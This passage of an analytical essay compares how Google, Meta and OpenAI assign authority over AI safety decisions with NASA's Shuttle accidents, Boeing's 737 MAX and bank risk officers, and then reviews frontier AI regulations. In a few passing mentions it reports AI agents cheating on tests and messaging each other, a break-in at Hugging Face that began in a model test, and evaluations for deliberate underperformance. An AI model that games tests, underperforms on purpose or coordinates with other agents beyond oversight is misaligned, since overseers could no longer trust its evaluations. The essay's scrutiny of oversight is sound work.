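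It is harder to say which body is appropriate. The February 2025 version gave three examples of bodies that could approve a response plan: the two DeepMind councils and Google's company-wide Trust and Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so approval from one could be enough. A council of DeepMind executives would know the model well but would include colleagues of the people who built it. The company-wide council would be further from the model's developers and would rely more on a summary. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

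The September 2025 version extended the review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also introduced explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 then added tracked capability levels below the critical ones in some areas. A reviewer who learns of a danger at the lower level has more time to ask for safeguards before the release date is fixed.

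Most faults fall well below these levels. For those, Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* says that experts review AI launches, but it doesn't make clear whether they can refuse one. According to Gemini's model cards, people outside the development team run what Google calls assurance evaluations. They give the developers only general findings and withhold the test questions, so the developers can't train the model to pass. Whoever decides on the launch also gets evidence that the developers did not produce. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this makes the second reviewer more independent. It would be useful to know whether any of these evaluators were among the 90 people who moved.

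Google can hold a model back. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that the company had delayed its flagship model by two months because internal tests showed weak performance in areas including coding. A safety objection raised during those months would have added almost no delay, but one raised just after the engineers had fixed the coding would have held up the release at a company whose cofounder, Sergey Brin, had told hundreds of staff in April to move faster.

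### The model card that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish the model card, the document that describes a model's training, tests and limits, until three weeks later, on 16 April. Google therefore did not require a finished public card before releasing the model.

Google answered that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company releases such versions in a limited way to get feedback, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She also said that Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming. Google published the card two months before the model became generally available in June, so by its own definition it published in time.

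But within days of the March release, Google had also let people use the model free of charge in the Gemini app. Someone asking it about a pathogen was using the same product whether Google called it "experimental" or "generally available". The framework's approval rule is also tied to general availability, so whoever chooses the label, likely someone who works on the product, has some authority over which checks must happen before the public can use the model. This resembles the preview that lets a product head get around a safety board's refusal, although nobody has shown that any reviewer at Google had refused.

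The late card also doesn't prove that the safety review was late, because a council could have read a complete internal report on 24 March while the public version was unfinished. Google has not named the body or person who approved the release, so outsiders can't work out the order of decisions from the order of publication. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the openness commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

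A late card also puts less pressure on the release decision than one due on launch day, because three weeks later people are already using the model and withdrawing it would be embarrassing.

Google seems to have become more careful with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon", and Dragan and Popa (2026) followed on 13 October with a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone, including outside testing and the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about six pages in total. A longer report gives outsiders more to dispute, though the same approval process can still produce it.

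### Meta's laboratory and its product group

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its research lab, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun. FAIR published its work openly and built the first Llama model. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, created a separate product group for generative AI, usually called GenAI, which took over Llama. Meta's most experienced researchers now worked in a different organization from the people responsible for the next model.

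GenAI released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised one model's high ranking on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the version people could download. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its rules differently. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions. After leaving the company, LeCun told the Financial Times that staff had "fudged" the results a little and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

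This dispute was about quality, and nobody has shown that Meta hid a danger. But a safety test is just as useless if the tested version differs from the released one, and Meta can't recall a Llama model once it has published the weights. A group that tests its own model and needs a good score by a deadline has a motive to choose the version that scores best, whether the test measures quality or safety.

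Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework two months earlier, one of twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It covered catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a high-risk model, and would stop developing a critical-risk one, until it had reduced the risk. Researchers inside and outside the company would inform the classification. Senior decision-makers would review it and make the final choice, but the framework did not assign this to a named office like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

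In the summer of 2025, after Llama 4, Zuckerberg put the AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In August, Wang divided it into four groups.

| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training the largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turning models into products |
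| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Computing systems and tools |

Superintelligence Labs later built Meta's 2026 Muse models. Under the 2025 plan, research, training and products had separate leaders who reported to the same person, making it a functional organization with one strong head. A tester in Friedman's group who found a fault in the weights would have had to persuade TBD Lab to fix it or, failing that, appeal to Wang, who also ran TBD Lab. None of the four groups had safety as its main task. Safety staff could still have worked inside each group or elsewhere at Meta, but the list of groups doesn't show which of them could stop a release.

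Meta was also changing how it reviewed ordinary product updates. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision. Meta said that people would still examine new and complicated questions and that only low-risk decisions would be automated. But the system judges whether an update is low-risk from answers supplied by the team responsible for it.

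### Chatbot rules that several departments approved

The clearest case of shared approval at Meta is a document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. In August 2025 Reuters reported that this document of more than 200 pages allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. The decision was therefore part of post-training as much as of release, and a launch committee would have seen only its effects.

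According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. Although the process formally required everyone to agree, the departments were probably checking for different things. A lawyer asks whether a rule could lead to a lawsuit, a policy specialist thinks about politicians, and an engineer wants a rule clear enough for contractors to apply. Each can do that job reasonably well without asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. With 200 pages to read, each may also have assumed that somebody else had studied the examples.

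Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. This explanation makes it harder to tell who was responsible for the passages. If they contradicted Meta's policy, either the people who approved the document did not notice or the actual policy was less clear than Stone suggested.

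Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day and asked who had approved the rules. Reuters had named departments and one office, but no person with the final say. This is a nearly pure example of Thompson's problem of many hands. Meta could have avoided it by having one executive sign the section on children, with the other departments as advisers. That executive might have made the same mistake, but would have had a reason to read the section.

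### What court documents add about Zuckerberg

Senior leadership also shaped the standards. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children. In early 2024, the company's head of child safety policy objected to romantic chatbots that presented themselves as under 18, even for adult users, and its global head of safety agreed. According to the filing, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions on chatbots than his staff had proposed.

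One employee wrote in March 2024 that they had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that GenAI's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". Meta replied that New Mexico was selecting documents to create a misleading picture. It said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

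Both can be true, because Meta could forbid explicit conversations and still reject parental controls. The messages that Reuters quoted are mostly colleagues' reports of what Zuckerberg thought, and an opponent in court chose them. But they date from the time of the decision and show safety staff raising a specific objection more than a year before Reuters published the standards.

The phrase "Mark decision" shows how a product group can invoke the chief executive's authority. If Zuckerberg had considered parental controls and rejected them, the safety staff had lost the argument. If GenAI's leaders were extending a more general remark of his, the real authority over the matter was theirs, and the safety staff had no easy way to find that out. A short written decision with Zuckerberg's name and reasons would have shown which was the case and let the staff check whether he had seen their evidence.

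### Where an objection would have had to go

Suppose a tester at each company had found in 2025 that a new model could help a beginner make a pathogen. At Google, she could have argued that the model had reached a critical capability level, and a governance body would then have had to approve a safety case before general availability. At Meta, she would have needed senior decision-makers to classify the risk as high. Google's procedure was firmer, though its tester might have had to act before an experimental release. The stakes would have been higher at Meta if the company planned to make the model's weights public.

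Neither company's framework for catastrophic risks would have helped with a chatbot that flirted with teenagers. At Google, the place to object was the expert launch review or the council that applies the AI principles. At Meta, someone had to object while several departments were approving the content standards. A launch reviewer who objected later would have been arguing against rules that the company's lawyers had already approved.

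Objections that no procedure covers go to executives. Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind for more than two years, describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* asking Dean in February 2026 to help get Google out of the US Department of Homeland Security's supply chain. Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. After months of unsuccessful advocacy, Turner resigned in June, citing a deal with the Pentagon. His complaint was about government contracts rather than a model launch, but it shows how little influence a safety researcher's position gives him when no rule requires anyone to answer him.

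Meta looks worse than Google here partly because a court case has exposed its messages. There is no comparable public record of what Google's executives wrote before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison doesn't show that they overrule their safety staff less often. Few people at either company can overrule the chief executive. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so its board can't easily make him reconsider. Pichai has no such control over Google's parent company, Alphabet, but its two founders, including Brin, together hold a majority of the votes.

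## Reporting lines in spaceflight, aviation and banking

The public can read what Meta's safety staff wrote about chatbots because a state attorney general sued the company. Most disputes inside AI companies leave no public record. But after NASA lost two Space Shuttles and two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, investigators questioned the people involved, read their messages and worked out where the warnings had stopped. There are also enough banks for economists to compare those that had powerful risk officers with those that did not.

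### Safety staff who depended on the Shuttle program

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-ring seals in a joint of a booster rocket. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, heard many hours of testimony before its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

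Many of NASA's safety staff worked for the people they were checking. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to supervisors whose job was to prepare the Shuttle for launch. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the safety and reliability of the Shuttle, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

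Shuttle program managers also lacked information. Until 1983, Marshall had to report its problems and trends to the managers of the whole program at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA then dropped most of this requirement, including the part on flight safety. Johnson's safety director had submitted the change, which he later described as an attempt to streamline the system. The type of joint that later failed showed O-ring damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. Nobody had assembled the data before the accident, although Marshall's head of quality admitted that the trend "just jumps off the page" once somebody does.

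The commission wanted a safety office that would report directly to NASA's administrator, have authority over safety work throughout the agency and be independent of its programs. NASA created a safety office that year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after a second Shuttle and another seven lives were lost, found that the office never got that authority. Safety staff at the space centers still depended on the programs for most of their money, and a program's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One official at Johnson held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities.

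Computing power could have the same effect in an AI company. A safety team may have its own executive, but if it has to ask the head of research for the processors to run its tests, the head of research has an influence over how many tests it runs that an org chart would not show.

### Where the warnings stopped

The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be around 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's teleconference with NASA from the testimony of people on both ends.

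Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. A senior official at Marshall said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. During the break, a more senior manager asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then recommended the launch.

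Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it wasn't, and could not do so with certainty. Someone had asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who objected most strongly, to quantify his concern, but he didn't have the data. OpenAI's testers were at a similar disadvantage in 2025, when they could say only that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off.

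The most senior people responsible for the launch never heard about Thiokol's objections. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's Shuttle manager, testified that he had decided not to take them to the next level of management. Around midnight he and a colleague telephoned the program manager at that level. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but apparently not the O-rings. The program manager, his superior at headquarters, the launch director and the head of Kennedy all testified that they had not known about the objections. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. Marshall's director had heard about the concern, but he had also seen Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch, and he passed nothing on.

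In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the Shuttle in orbit. The program's managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Other engineers at Johnson Space Center and Langley Research Center exchanged worried emails that never reached the team managing the mission. At its meeting, that team heard a three-minute summary of a 40-minute damage briefing. The briefing mentioned only at the bottom of one slide that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little. Columbia broke up during its return to Earth on 1 February.

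Before each accident, the people higher up got a short document that left out how worried some engineers were. Marshall's director saw a signature, and Columbia's managers saw a reassuring summary. A safety officer at an AI company who approves a launch from a two-page report has the same problem if the report leaves out who disagreed and why.

### Structural secrecy and normalization of deviance

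Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began to study the disaster. She had read the commission's report as a story of "amoral, calculating managers", but records at the National Archives showed her that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

Vaughan attributes both accidents to three factors that worked together: structural secrecy, the normalization of deviance and a culture of production, in which pressure to save money and keep to the schedule encouraged NASA to keep launching rather than stop to analyze the danger thoroughly. *System Effects* defines structural secrecy as the way an organization's structure, and its members' dependence on one another for information, "obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight".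 This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, but the senior people had no reason to think either was dangerous. NASA's readiness review before each flight had four levels, and anyone could challenge the evidence. But each level relied on analysis by the project that had built the part, so the later reviewers mostly repeated the first reviewers' judgment.

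Normalization of deviance is the process by which people gradually accept something they once regarded as a fault, because it keeps happening without a disaster. The Shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings or foam to damage the Shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that after the first incident, engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the Shuttle could tolerate it. This set a precedent, and they took further incidents as evidence that the Shuttle was behaving as expected. When a worse incident occurred, they expanded the record of what the Shuttle had survived to include it, which the board compared to an elastic waistband. After an incident, several flights often passed without another, which made it seem that a fix had worked.

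In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than similar earlier ones and scheduled the corrective action for after Columbia's flight.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, if staff saw the agents' messages to each other as one more case of routine cheating. But NASA formally accepted its faults over years of flights, while OpenAI's staff had only a few weeks between the first known messages and the break-in at Hugging Face. The idea applies better to tests that compare a new model with its predecessor. If a company tolerates a slightly higher rate of deception in each release, the rate can rise a lot over ten releases without anyone having approved the total increase.

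### The independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA tried to fix the problem by setting up a safety office. The Columbia board wanted to change who controlled the technical requirements. The Shuttle program was responsible for the schedule, the cost and the technical requirements, and could waive those requirements. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA had listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the Shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers.

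The board's model was the US Navy, whose nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's submarine safety program, a manager who wants to loosen a requirement needs approval from a separate organization that is responsible for the requirements and does not have to meet the manager's deadline. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks launches for the US Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum. Military and commercial launches also differ in other ways, so the checks probably account for only part of the gap.

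The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with sole power to grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a Shuttle was ready to launch. Its power over anomalies would address normalization directly, because a project could no longer reclassify its own fault as routine.

NASA tried two versions. In the first, the chief engineer gave named experts personal authority over the rules for a system or a technical field and paid them from a central fund. The group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again felt that this met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. Vaughan, who had worked on the board's staff, saw more resistance. NASA had begun to build a safety center before the board published its report, then learned that the board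 meant something else. Many insiders thought the recommended structure put accountability in the wrong place.

About a year later, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the space centers' existing engineering departments. In *The Role of Governance*, Griffin described two chains of command, one for programs and one for the centers and their technical staff, that meet only at the top of NASA.

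| | Before the Columbia accident | The board's recommendation | NASA's second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can waive a technical rule** | The Shuttle program | The independent authority alone | Technical staff outside the program's chain of command |
| **Who pays the people checking** | Largely the program | Headquarters | Funds separate from the programs |
| **Where a dispute goes** | The program's managers | The authority, on technical questions | Up both chains, if necessary to the administrator |

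The second version was a compromise. The people with technical authority were again close to the work, which should have made them better informed, but they were also colleagues of the engineers whose work they judged.

The program's 2006 decision to launch the Shuttle Discovery tested this system. The technical side appealed because more foam might break off the tank, and no lower level could settle the dispute, so it went to Griffin. He let the launch go ahead, and the crew returned safely. Griffin saw the appeal as proof that the system worked, and it did bring the disagreement to him, whereas in 1986 a manager at Marshall had kept a similar dispute to himself. But the safe return is weak evidence that Griffin's decision was right, since Columbia's managers had also relied on flights that returned safely.

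The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is limited evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun to inspect the Shuttle in orbit, so any improvement in safety may have come from those changes instead.

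Still, the reform has lasted longer than the one after Challenger. Budget cuts had reduced the safety staff again within about a decade of that accident. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a later training presentation, lists separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and National Academies briefing notes confirm that their funding is independent of the programs. The December 2023 revision of NASA's governance policy, which sets out who decides what, still covers technical authority. An earlier revision updated the Formal Dissent procedure.

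Nobody at the AI companies has quite this role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, but the officer may also be a research executive, whereas the Columbia board wanted an authority with no responsibility for the schedule.

### Boeing's engineers and the regulator's representatives

Boeing's outside regulator could refuse a design, but many of the people checking the design for the regulator worked for Boeing. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

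The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these representatives itself, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed them. A representative might therefore have to tell the FAA about a problem that would delay the airplane her managers were trying to finish. Boeing's other engineers reported mainly to the business leaders of each airplane program and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer.

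The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. The committee called the representatives' position an inherent conflict of interest and described several occasions when they knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA.

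The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing ran of its representatives in 2016, during the MAX's certification. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that many of the people acting for the regulator felt they also answered to someone else, though it doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision.

Separating the representatives from Boeing would not have solved everything, because even the FAA's own specialists, who were independent of Boeing, answered to FAA managers. The committee found cases in which the specialists objected to a design and the managers sided with the company.

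In September 2019, after a review by its board, Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. It also created a safety organization under the chief engineer and a safety committee of the board. This was the closest a large company has come to the change NASA made. Boeing took engineers out of the reporting line responsible for delivering the product. OpenAI's 2026 reorganization moved in the opposite direction by putting its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research.

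Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture, and the panel published its findings in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between what senior executives said about safety and what other employees experienced. Boeing had by then reorganized the management of its FAA representatives, and the panel found that this had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with the representatives or retaliate against them. But managers could still affect a representative's salary and furlough ranking.

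Seven weeks before the panel published its review, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without its four bolts, and nobody had recorded the removal. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and named ineffective oversight by the FAA as a contributing cause.

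This accident shows that the 2019 change was narrow, not that it failed, because the change mainly concerned engineers and the fault arose in manufacturing. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the same factory, had urged the head of the 737 program in 2018 to stop production because tired workers under schedule pressure were making mistakes, but production continued. The new reporting line from engineers to the chief engineer did little to help someone in his position raise such a warning. AI companies risk making a similarly narrow change if they give safety staff more power over launches. That power wouldn't cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

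### Banks with powerful risk officers

NASA and Boeing are only two cases, and investigators examined both because of serious failures. Economists have studied larger numbers of banks, including many that came through the 2007–2008 financial crisis in good shape. A bank's chief risk officer has a job similar to a safety executive's. Traders and lenders earn money by taking risks, and the officer is supposed to stop them from taking too many.

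Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. It covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

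Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better performance and lower tail risk during it. The study measured tail risk by how far a company's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next.

The index reflects the officer's status more than the reporting line. Pay is a sensible measure of status, because a bank that pays its risk officer a tenth of what it pays its head of trading has shown that it gives the head of trading's opinion more weight. Clark and colleagues likewise found that car projects went faster when the project manager had the rank of a department head. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their safety executives.

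Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared reporting lines at US banks in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of the usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were not associated with better results, and some were associated with worse ones. However, the study measured results for shareholders, and what benefits them in a crisis may not be safest for everyone else.

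Neither study shows that a bank becomes safer by promoting its risk officer. A cautious chief executive may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, so the officer could be a sign of the caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. That removes the effect of any caution that stays constant, but a new chief executive who strengthens the risk officer's role and cuts risk at the same time would still produce the same pattern. Risk officers could also look less effective than they are, because a bank that plans to take bigger risks has more need of a strong one.

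The same difficulty applies to AI. If Anthropic has fewer serious incidents than its competitors over the next few years, its named officer and outside evaluators may deserve some of the credit, but so may the attitudes that led the company to introduce them. There are too few frontier companies to separate the two effects statistically.

### How far the comparison goes

A technical authority needs technical rules to enforce. NASA's engineers could specify a temperature for an O-ring, and an airliner has to meet thousands of written requirements developed over decades, many of them after crashes. AI companies know far fewer of the ways a model can fail. An officer can refuse to waive a test for biological risk, but cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has thought of. David Robinson's proposal that AI laboratories should work like nuclear plants faces the same problem. The Shuttle was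 closer to AI in this respect, because engineers did not fully understand why the O-rings eroded or the foam came off. The Columbia board criticized NASA for treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one.

AI companies also work much faster. The Shuttle flew about five times a year, and Boeing spent more than five years on the MAX before the FAA certified it. In 2026, OpenAI planned major releases for consecutive months. An appeal that takes two weeks to reach the top is a minor delay for an airliner but could take up half the time between two models. An AI company might therefore need to let lower-level staff who already have the authority and the test results settle most disputes. But it can withdraw a model from its own servers, while NASA could not call back a Shuttle after launch.

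The accident reports may also make dependent safety staff look worse than they are. Investigators describe an organization after it has produced a disaster, and they rarely study the many occasions on which an engineer with a conflict of interest spoke up and a manager listened. The bank studies avoid this bias and their results also favor independence, but they are about loans and share prices.

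The biggest difference between AI and industries like aviation and banking is the regulator. The FAA's oversight of Boeing was weak, but the agency could still ground the MAX in the United States for 20 months, and bank supervisors can examine a bank's books and order it to make changes. A chief engineer at Boeing who refuses to sign off can cite a federal rule that the chief executive can't change, while the head of safety at an AI company mostly has to rely on the company's own framework, which the people she is arguing with can revise.

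## What laws and proposals require companies to assign

Until recently, AI companies could decide whether to make a specific person responsible for the safety of their models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now adopted rules for frontier developers, and researchers have proposed stricter ones. Judging by the failures at OpenAI and xAI, these rules are most useful if they identify a responsible person, give someone the power to stop work, apply before a model's release and protect people who object.

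### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The safety chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

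California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the payments news site The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

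The table goes by each law's main duties. A dash means that those duties do not answer the question.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| **Responsible person** | Suggests specific posts | No, the company describes its own governance | – | – |
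| **Power to stop work** | Nobody in particular, but the company must reduce risks it finds unacceptable | Nobody in particular | – | – |
| **Stages before release** | Yes, throughout development | Yes, including internal use | As far as the company's framework covers them | As far as the company's framework covers them |
| **Protection of dissent** | Yes, as a sign of a healthy risk culture | Yes, for certain safety staff | – | – |

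In the Thursday launch example, Ines could tell Marc that the European Code bars the company from releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and someone has to apply them to her four trials. The Code also requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in only in late July, so the messages that staff saw in May and June would not have started the five-day period.

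According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make promises more serious, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework requires a named officer to approve every launch violates it by launching without her approval, but a violation is much harder to prove if the framework promises only an appropriate internal review.

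### Four jobs in the European Code, and OpenAI's answer

The Code is the only one of the four that details who should do what. It distinguishes four responsibilities and suggests who could hold each. A company that follows the suggestions is presumed to comply, though it may comply in another way.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is an example of how a company may interpret such duties. It is OpenAI's official framework under the California law and the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU.

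| Responsibility | Holder the Code suggests | Holder in OpenAI's public document |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A board committee or another independent body | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, for EU purposes |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products | No specific post |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who runs neither research nor products | No specific post |
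| Assuring the board that it is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example | Legal and compliance reviews, no specific post |

The Code draws on both sides of the argument over OpenAI's reorganization by making the people who build the models responsible for managing the risks and giving the monitoring to an executive who has no model to deliver. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety could therefore manage the risks but would not fit the description of the monitor, and neither would a Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic who is also the chief science officer. Both companies could assign the monitoring to somebody else or argue that their own arrangement works equally well. The Code also requires boards to check that the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that has to ask the head of research for processors could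 cite that rule.

OpenAI's document devotes one of its twenty pages to responsibility. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with Californian law and another, in Ireland, for complying with the European Code. This identifies which company regulators can fine, but the document doesn't say whom an engineer should contact about a worrying test result. On the main decision, it says that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development", without specifying who approves it. For details it refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates.

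OpenAI's document lists more posts that can propose changes to it than posts that can stop a model. The Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership, the head of safety systems, the head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel may all propose updates. The legal department runs the process, and important changes go to two boards. The post of head of Preparedness became doubtful about two months later, when OpenAI divided up the Preparedness team's work.

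The new document widens the range of risks OpenAI has to consider. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, and it adds harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework, so OpenAI may have given European officials names that the public doesn't have.

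### Grading the frameworks

In a study done at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve developers to see what such documents commit companies to. They used 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for not mentioning it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher graded the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

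Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean a company is worse than its competitors. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

| Governance criterion | Result among the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Clear owners for each risk | Microsoft 75%, Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, the rest 25% or less |
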